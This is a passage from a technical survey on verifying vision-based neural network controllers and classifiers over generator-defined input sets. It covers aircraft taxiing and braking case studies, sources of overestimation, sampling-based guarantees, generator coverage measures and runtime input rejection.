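Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) The aircraft's state is its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from a wing camera's image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

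Katz and colleagues' conditional GAN takes p, θ and two latent variables and produces a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The latent variables represent what p and θ don't specify, mainly how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines whether a centreline dash is in view. They trained the GAN on 10,000 simulated images from one 200-metre stretch. Because most verifiers couldn't handle the original generator, they trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it.

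During training, the latent variables ranged from −1 to 1. In the first verification results, values near the ends often produced images with artefacts, so the researchers cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removes spurious inputs, but also 36% of the latent square and any realistic images generated from that part.

The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high.
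2. Join the generator to the controller and compute the smallest and largest steering angle for any state in a cell and any latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a box that contains every possible next state, and mark all the cells it touches as reachable.
4. Repeat from the newly marked cells.

If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. The undecided cells on the runway lie near the edges, where the aircraft points outwards and probably can't turn in time. When the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

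Katz and colleagues found that the network's estimates had similar errors on generated and real images, and that nine simulated journeys looked alike with either. They also used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce to each training image. The share of training images with a match within a chosen distance measures recall. In the worst case, the closest match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. Using this measure, they also found that a second small generator had learned to produce only views between the dashes.

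The "real" images here come from the simulator, and the measure can't detect conditions that are missing from the training images. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. A close match also doesn't guarantee the same steering angle, since small pixel changes can alter a network's output, as adversarial examples show.

### How the error compounds

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two reasons why this procedure overestimates the reachable states.

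One-step error arises because the procedure computes the range of steering angles for a cell and then combines it with the range of states, as if any angle could occur in any state. Suppose a vehicle is between 0 and 1 metre from a line and its controller always halves the distance. The next distance is between 0 and 0.5 metres. But if the verifier combines a distance between 0 and 1 with a correction between 0 and 0.5 as if they were independent, it gets a range from −0.5 to 1, which is three times as wide as the true range.

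Multi-step error comes from rounding each step's result up to whole cells. In Cai and colleagues' second test, a car has to brake for a stationary vehicle up to 60 metres away. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. A car in the slowest, most distant cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds, but that can take it into the next cell. The procedure then treats that whole cell as reachable and rounds up again at the next step. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the reachable set extends to the obstacle, although a car at 0.3 metres per second would have travelled only about 1.5 metres.

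To reduce the one-step error, Cai and colleagues included the equations of motion in the verification problem, so that each steering angle stayed matched to its state. For braking, they added the equations as a final network layer. This failed for taxiing because the bounds on the steering angle became so loose that its tangent was unbounded. For that task, they used an exact verifier that tracks how outputs depend on inputs, together with a linear approximation of the motion that accounts for the approximation error.

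Unrolling the loop can reduce the multi-step error. This method chains two or three copies of the generator, controller and equations into one network and rounds to cells only at the end. Each copy adds its own latent variables. On the taxiing system, the final reachable region shrank from 661 cells with the original procedure to 383 with composition alone and 240 with two unrolled steps. The second unrolled step raised the total computing time from 51 to 3,955 hours.

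The braking system uses images of 32 by 32 pixels and 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues also varied how often the controller acts:

| Decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

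A controller that makes fewer decisions per second brakes slightly worse but is much easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings. So the verification method, rather than the car's behavior, causes most of the undecided cells at 20 decisions per second.

These proofs cover almost none of the image variation the generator learned, unless it largely ignores its latent variables. The four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the proofs only cover values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each. The chance that four values drawn independently from that distribution all fall in this range is about four in a billion.

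The VNN-COMP benchmark with generated camera images of vehicles, already part of *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, uses a similar generator but checks single images, without a controller or a loop. It connects the generator to the discriminator, which also estimates the distance to the vehicle in an image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance, so it concerns the image generator.

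### Sampling the starting states

Covering every starting state with cells becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, draw N starting states at random and verify each one for K steps. The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it samples the starting states but still covers the worst combination of latent values at every step. If the verifier proves V of the N states safe, then with confidence 1 − δ

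P(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.03, so 1,900 successful proofs guarantee safety from at least 92% of starting states. If all 2,000 proofs succeeded, this formula would guarantee 97%, while the zero-failure formula from the section on text would guarantee 99.85%. A tighter bound would therefore help when nearly every proof succeeds.

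They also train the controller to be easier to verify. The training penalises wide bounds on the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, concentrates on the starting states with the worst bounds and gradually increases K. This gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three existing methods in simulated taxiing, in simulated lane following and on a one-tenth-scale car on a physical track. The images were again only 8 by 16 pixels, with ten latent variables.

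To extend the guarantee to the real camera, Ma and colleagues assume that for every state and environmental condition, some latent code produces an image within ε of the camera's. They put an epsilon ball around each generated image. If the assumption holds, the enlarged set contains every image the camera can produce. They argue that the assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator, but neither establishes a value of ε that holds for every image.

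This assumption is especially demanding in a control loop because it must hold for every image. Suppose each image had an independent 1% chance of falling outside the set. At one decision per second, 16 seconds of taxiing would involve 16 images, and all of them would fall inside the set 85% of the time. At 20 decisions per second, ten seconds of braking would involve 200 images, and all of them would fall inside only 13% of the time. Consecutive images resemble each other, so real misses would probably cluster, and more journeys would have no misses than if misses were independent.

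### Removing the latent variables

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, argue that latent variables are poorly suited to verification. GANs use them to generate diverse images, whereas verification requires the particular images that correspond to a given state. Latent variables also have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range is right, and a wide range makes the reachable set grow rapidly. (Yuang Geng's group is separate from the one that worked on activation patterns.)

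Their deterministic world model is a decoder that takes only the state, so each state has exactly one image. Training minimises

L = L_rec + λ · ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²,

where I is the true image, Î is the decoded one and λ = 0.001. L_rec is the squared pixel error, with extra weight on dark pixels because the important objects in their images are dark. The second term penalises decoded images that lead the controller to a different action.

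Geng and colleagues tested the model on three standard control tasks with images of 96 by 96 pixels: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging a pendulum upright. For each small cell of starting states, the verifier had to prove that the system is in its goal region after 20 steps. To estimate the right answer, they ran 100 simulations per cell with the true images. The GAN's latent variables ranged from −0.8 to 0.8. The last two columns of the table refer to a correction for the difference between model and camera:

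| Task | Successful cells proved, GAN | Successful cells proved, deterministic | Deterministic, with margin for model error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 76.4% | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.093 |
| Car on hill | – | 96.4% | 94.1% | 0.022 |
| Pendulum | 76.2% | 92.9% | 64.6% | 0.049 |

For the car, the GAN version gave every cell the same verdict, so its result is uninformative.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Geng and colleagues run the system with its true images from k random starting states, run the model from the same states, and record the largest gap between the two paths for each pair. For a 95% guarantee, they sort the gaps from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95(k + 1), rounded up. With 99 runs, this is the 95th smallest gap. A new run from the same distribution has at least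 a 95% chance of a gap no larger than this. They then widen the final reachable set by this margin and check whether it still fits inside the goal.

The goal is to keep the pole within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright. Subtracting a margin of 0.093 leaves 0.116 radians, or 6.7 degrees, which explains why so few proofs still hold. The margin bounds the combined error in all the state variables, so a separate bound on the angle error would probably be smaller. With the GAN, the margin for this task was 1.472, which is larger than the 0.209 radians allowed.

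The 95% is also an average over all starting states. The exceptions could all lie in one cell, in which case a proof for that cell would mean little. The guarantee requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so runs in sunshine don't give a margin for snow. A later version of the paper claims its guarantees only for the model and leaves the transfer to the real system to future work.

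The experiments support the claim that unnecessary latent variables loosen the proof. But in these three tasks the state fully determines the image, so removing the latent variables can't discard any real variation. On the runway, the same p and θ can occur with or without a centreline dash in view. An average of the two views minimises squared error, as it does in a VAE, so a deterministic model would produce a faint dash that the camera never records, and the proof would leave out both real views. Weather and lighting cause the same problem on a larger scale, and the later version of the paper acknowledges that large lighting changes may be difficult for the model.

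Removing the latent variables doesn't eliminate the overestimate either. In the later version, bounding the decoder and controller caused on average 67% to 78% of what remained, depending on the task.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep a few latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as lighting. They record these quantities in the simulator together with each training image. The state determines the layout of the scene, and the latent variables z adjust its appearance by rescaling and shifting each channel h of the image or of the decoder's last features:

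h′ = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z).

The user can therefore state the input set as a range of conditions.

On the colour version of the braking system, the model scored 0.823 on structural similarity to unseen images, where 1 is a perfect match. A GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489. This measure favours the new model because its training directly rewards structural similarity. All the images are simulated, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to a real camera.

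They also improved the verifier, which works forwards from the starting states and backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. With the original GAN on the greyscale braking system, it decided all 10,000 cells, including the 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left open. It proved 6,536 safe, 3,774 of them through the backward analysis, and found crashes from the other 3,464. This took 1,043 GPU-hours. Latent variables therefore didn't prevent a complete answer here, but the benchmark's narrow latent range makes it a weak test of Geng and colleagues' objection.

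With the new colour model, the verifier ran for 550 GPU-hours, proving 4,677 cells safe and finding crashes that start from 3,498 others. It had not yet analysed most of the remaining 1,825. For this test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's distance estimator with a simpler network that is easier to verify.

In training, the lighting stays the same during each journey, but in the proof it can change to any permitted value at every step. The input set for a whole journey therefore includes unrealistic sequences in which the light flickers between its extremes 20 times a second. A proof of safety for this set also holds for steady light, but a crash that occurs only under such flicker may never happen on a road.

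## Testing whether a learned set matches real inputs

A proof over a learned set covers the pictures a generator can produce, but a user wants a guarantee for the pictures a camera will take. Training the generator doesn't ensure that the set includes all of those.

Suppose the two-pixel example gains a third pixel that turns bright when a person wears glasses, and the network is f(x) = x₂ − x₁ − x₃ + 0.5. If the decoder always leaves x₃ at 0, a verifier can prove that f is at least 0.5 on every decoded picture. But a real picture with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 0.6 gives an output of −0.1. The proof therefore makes the network look insensitive to glasses even though its output depends on them.

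Hanspal and Lomuscio give two reasons why a decoder can lose a feature. The encoder may map pictures with and without the feature to the same code, or the decoder may be too simple to draw it. The feature may also be missing from the training data. If a condition occurs in one picture out of 100,000, a training set of 10,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. Even a generator that matched its data perfectly would become outdated if a new camera or road sign came into use.

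### When a proof carries over to a real input

A real picture doesn't have to be identical to a decoded one for the proof to be useful. Suppose a verifier has proved that f(g(z)) ≥ m for every code z in Z, and the property only requires f to be positive. The number m is the margin. Let L limit how fast f can change, so that for any two inputs x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

If a real input x lies within η of some decoded picture g(z), then

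f(x) ≥ f(g(z)) − L·η ≥ m − L·η.

The property therefore holds at x whenever L·η is smaller than m.

In the original two-pixel example, f(x) = x₂ − x₁ + 0.5 and the margin is 0.5. Raising x₁ by η and lowering x₂ by η reduces the output by 2η, so L = 2 in the max norm. The proof covers every real input less than 0.5/2 = 0.25 from the V of decoded pictures. It does not cover the point (1, 0.4), where f = −0.1, because that point is 0.3 from the V.

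The permitted distance η shrinks as the number of pixels grows. A single node that sums 784 pixels with weights of average size 0.5 has L = 392, so a margin of 5 covers only pictures in which every pixel is within about 0.013 of the decoded one, or about three steps of brightness. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives a valid L, but this L can be far larger than necessary, which makes the permitted η even smaller.

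For a classifier, the real picture must also have the same right answer as the decoded one. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, include this requirement in a similar condition. They study classifiers with two classes that learn from generated pictures. Let f be the classifier's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and let f* be the score of an ideal classifier. Around each generated picture x on which the two agree, they draw a ball of radius

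r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L* ),

where L* limits how fast f* can change. If f(x) = 3, L = 10, f*(x) = 2 and L* = 20, the radius is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.1. Neither score changes sign inside the ball, so the classifier still agrees with the ideal one there. On real pictures, its error rate exceeds the ideal classifier's by at most the share of pictures that lie outside all the balls. For photographs, nobody knows f* or L*, so a user can't calculate these radii.

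### Adding a ball around every decoded picture

A verifier can do without L if it checks the neighbourhood of the decoded pictures directly. The input set becomes

S = { g(z) + d : z is in Z, ‖d‖∞ ≤ η },

and the verifier's inputs are the code z and the change d. The price is that every pixel can vary again. With eight latent dimensions and MNIST pictures, there are 8 + 784 = 792 inputs. Halving the range of each code once gives 256 boxes, but halving all the ranges gives 2⁷⁹². The verifier then has to split on neurons, and a larger η makes more of them unstable.

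Ma and colleagues put a ball around each generated image of their simulated runway, but those images had only 128 pixels. The VeriFlow experiment on full MNIST pictures used a radius of 0.001 for its proof. The closest member of Wong and Kolter's learned sets typically differed from the real corrupted photograph by about 0.07 per pixel, 70 times that radius. The enlarged set also contains decoded pictures with added noise, and if η is large, some of them may belong to another class.

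### Checking the distance on a sample

To find out how many real inputs lie within η of the decoded set, a user can take 1,000 inputs that were not used in training. The user encodes each input, replaces any code outside Z with the nearest code in Z, decodes the result and records the largest difference in any pixel. Another code in Z might decode to a closer image, so this procedure can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it.

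If all 1,000 inputs lie within η, the zero-failure formula from the section on text gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of inputs lie outside the enlarged set. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about three million inputs.

The user can also measure the 1,000 distances first and then set η to the largest, and the 0.3% limit still applies. Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used for control loops, gives a smaller η if the user is willing to leave out more inputs, for example 5%.

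A plain test gives a similar guarantee with less work, since it needs no generator or proof. If the network makes no mistakes on 1,000 fresh inputs, its error rate is below 0.3% with the same confidence. But a developer who changes the network in response to the test needs new inputs for the next test. The distances don't depend on the network, so one sample works for every property that a verifier later proves about any network on the enlarged set. Measuring the distances also requires no labels.

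The 0.3% limit doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose an input outside the set every time. It also doesn't hold after the environment changes, such as when the test sample was collected in summer and the network is later used in snow. Even in unchanged conditions, the missing 0.3% could be a whole category, such as every picture taken at night.

### Measures of a generator's coverage

Researchers who build generative models usually measure quality in other ways. Reconstruction error is the most similar to η, but an average over pixels can hide large differences. For example, a mean squared error of 0.005 on an MNIST image allows three pixels to flip completely from black to white, which is a distance of 1 in the max norm.

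Hanspal and Lomuscio measure distances between codes instead. They draw a line between the codes of two poses of an object, create and encode pictures of the poses in between, and measure how far those codes lie from the line. Training the VAE reduced these distances, and encouraging the encoder and decoder to be inverses of each other reduced them further, though the verification results hardly changed. Since this test compares only codes, it can't detect a feature that the encoder ignores.

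Precision and recall compare a sample of generated pictures with a sample of real ones. A pretrained network usually turns each picture into a list of features first. A program then draws a ball around each picture, large enough to reach its nearest neighbours in its own sample. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside the balls around real ones, so a low value suggests that the learned set contains spurious inputs. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside the balls around generated ones, so a low value suggests that the set is missing real inputs.

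Outliers can distort both, as *Enhancing Stability in Training Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks via Selective Data Matching* (2021) notes. Suppose each picture has a single feature, the generated pictures have values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, and the ball around each one reaches its nearest generated neighbour. The ball around 10 has a radius of 9.8, so it contains all the real pictures, which are at 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Recall is 100%, although the generator produced nothing near them. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called coverage, which draws the balls around the real pictures instead and counts how many contain a generated one. Those balls have a radius of 0.1 here, so coverage is zero.

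Coverage also has faults. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data for which it was known how a good measure should behave. In one check, the real and generated points lie on two spheres of different sizes and never coincide, so every measure should give a low score. In another, the generator drops nine of ten clusters. All the measures failed many of the checks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a decoder covers the real inputs, and it doesn't provide an η for the transfer condition.

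People can judge whether a generated picture still matches its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, showed the output of five testing tools to 220 people, with two people judging each picture. One tool, Sinvad, changes a number in a generative model's latent code, which is similar to moving within a latent set. People recognised 90% of its altered house numbers as house numbers, but only 9% of these still showed the original digit. For handwritten digits, the figures were 100% and 58%. Sinvad keeps only pictures for which the classifier's prediction differs from the original label, so a random step in latent space would probably change the digit less often. Still, if a verifier requires the original label throughout a latent set, many of its counterexamples could be pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

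Riccio and Tonella count a picture as valid if a person can confidently label it. They distinguish this from realism, since people may recognise a dog in a digitally altered picture that looks nothing like a real photograph. So a person's ability to label a picture doesn't show that it could occur in use.

### Real and generated pictures are easy to tell apart

Several recent studies train a classifier to distinguish real images from generated ones. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) did this with CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that turns noise into an image step by step. It found a clear gap and concluded that real and generated images lie on distinct manifolds. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) also used such classifiers and concluded that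 generators are much further from natural data than researchers had thought.

Odunlami and colleagues showed that a network can do well on generated pictures and still fail on real ones. They used four modern image generators to recreate ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, 32,200 pictures in all, and found that a classifier could separate real from generated pictures almost perfectly. They then trained networks on generated pictures with the right labels and real pictures with the wrong labels. These networks had error rates of up to 0.5% on generated pictures and as high as 99.25% on real ones. A test or proof that uses only the generated pictures could not detect the errors on real ones.

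Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network that does well on generated pictures but badly on real ones. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different architectures only on generated pictures, the networks that made fewer errors on generated pictures also tended to make fewer on real ones. For one generator, the error on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real ones.

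Generated pictures can also be easy to distinguish from real ones that are very close to them. If a generator made every pixel value even, a network could learn to recognise its pictures, yet each might be within 1/255 of a real one. The transfer condition could still hold for a network whose output changes slowly enough. A network trained on reversed labels would not qualify, because it would have to change its answer within that distance, which requires a very large L.

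*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) estimates the mismatch between generated and real pictures from a classifier's errors. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. If a classifier misclassifies 4% of generated pictures and 10% of real ones, this distance is at least 6 percentage points. If a set contains 90% of the generated pictures, the share of real pictures it contains can be lower than 90% by at most this distance. Guaranteeing that share therefore requires an upper limit on the distance, but the error rates only give a lower one. A large gap between the error rates can show that a generator is poor, but a poor generator may also have a small gap. On FashionMNIST, the four generators had similar gaps, so the lower limit couldn't clearly distinguish between them.

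This calculation may guarantee nothing for a VAE. The VAE's decoded pictures lie on a surface with few dimensions, and if almost no real picture lies exactly on that surface, the total variation distance is 100%. A proof can then cover real pictures only through an allowance such as η.

### Rejecting inputs while the system runs

The system can also check each input as it arrives. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* sketches a "defensive" design in which a detector returns an error for unfamiliar inputs and passes the others to the network.

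If a verifier has proved the property on the enlarged set, the check can be exact. The system accepts x only if its code e(x) lies in Z and no pixel of x differs from the decoded picture g(e(x)) by more than η. Every accepted input then lies in the enlarged set, even if it comes from an attacker or a changed environment. The proof covers the network's output, but if the required output depends on a label, that label could still be wrong. As with the monitor on Audi's network, the guarantee doesn't extend to rejected inputs. The system needs another way to handle those, such as a person to read the envelopes a mail sorter rejects or a second way to steer a car.

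A rising rejection rate can mean that conditions have changed. If the sampling check used the same test and estimated that less than 0.3% of inputs fall outside the set, 30 rejections among 1,000 inputs would strongly suggest that the inputs no longer come from the same source.

Existing detectors use less exact tests. Riccio and Tonella compared two that rely on how well a VAE reconstructs an image. DAIV, the detector from *Distribution-Aware Testing*, sets its threshold where it best separates familiar data from a foreign data set, such as digits from clothing. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training data and lets the user choose the rate of false alarms, but this doesn't limit how many foreign images it accepts. At 20 images per second, a rate of 1% would cause a false alarm every five seconds on average, and the 0.01% that Riccio and Tonella used would cause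 one about every eight minutes.

The errors are small on easy comparisons. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* reports that its VAE wrongly rejected 0.3% of MNIST digits and accepted 1.4% of clothing pictures. In the test with house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, the VAE wrongly rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and accepted 6.2% of the photographs. PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates a picture's density directly, rejected 2% and accepted 10.7%.

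The detectors disagree much more about altered pictures. DLFuzz is a testing tool that adds slight noise to a picture. The VAE rejected from less than 1% to 46% of DLFuzz's digits, depending on the classifier DLFuzz was attacking, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. In Riccio and Tonella's study, whenever the two human assessors agreed about a DLFuzz digit, they accepted it.

The next table compares the detectors with the assessors on some of the other pictures, again counting only those on which both assessors agreed. DeepXplore alters pixels directly, and DeepJanus redraws digits from their outlines. "Valid" and "invalid" are the assessors' judgements.

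| Pictures | Valid, accepted by DAIV | Valid, accepted by SelfOracle | Invalid, accepted by DAIV | Invalid, accepted by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 10 of 75 | 15 of 75 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 0 of 46 | 0 of 46 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| House numbers, Sinvad | 67 of 67 | 67 of 67 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

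Across all the tools and data sets, the detectors agreed with people 78% of the time, but they failed badly on some combinations of tool and data set. On the DeepXplore digits, both detectors rejected most of the valid pictures and accepted every invalid one. They rejected nearly all the DeepJanus house numbers, which were black and white, unlike the training photographs. On ImageNet, they accepted every picture from every tool. Riccio and Tonella explain that the VAEs had learned so many low-level features that they could rebuild almost any image, including ones that people saw as incoherent patches.

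### Does such a proof deserve the name?

The main objection to these proofs is that they still depend on an unproved assumption, now about the generator. Hanspal and Lomuscio call the lack of guarantees on a latent set's completeness a "valid concern" and say it is why researchers seldom verify networks on such sets. Toledo and colleagues, for example, write that a latent radius of five standard deviations covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is a share of a normal distribution over latent codes, and the share of real pictures in the decoded set could be much lower. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that further studies are needed to guarantee that the generator is faithful to the real inputs.

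Using a second learned model to check the first doesn't remove the assumption. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark with generated camera images, where the discriminator checks images from the generator in the same GAN. If both have learned the same mistake, the proof can succeed on images that show the vehicle at the wrong distance.

Wu and colleagues argue that the method is useful whether or not the proof succeeds, because a successful proof establishes robustness on a large class of inputs and a counterexample shows which of the two models is at fault. Robey, a member of the same team, adds in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) that mismatches between a specification and reality are common in formal verification. Hanspal and Lomuscio argue that if developers use latent sets anyway, a proof is better than a test, because no number of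 samples can cover a continuous set.

Counterexamples help only when a proof fails. In the example with the glasses, the proof succeeds, so the verifier returns no picture to inspect. A developer could discover the missing feature only by comparing decoded pictures with real ones.

As Robey points out, handwritten specifications also depart from reality. Yang and Rinard's model of a road assumed a perfectly black sky, an assumption that a noisy camera would violate. An engineer can find that assumption by reading the model, but nobody can tell from a decoder's weights that it never generates glasses.

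The verifier proves the property for the decoded pictures and, if the set includes a ball, for everything within η of them. A developer has to measure whether real inputs lie in that set. The developer can report the proof and the measurement separately, for example by stating that a verifier proved the property within 0.02 of the decoded set and that 1,000 out of 1,000 fresh pictures from the same camera lay within that distance.
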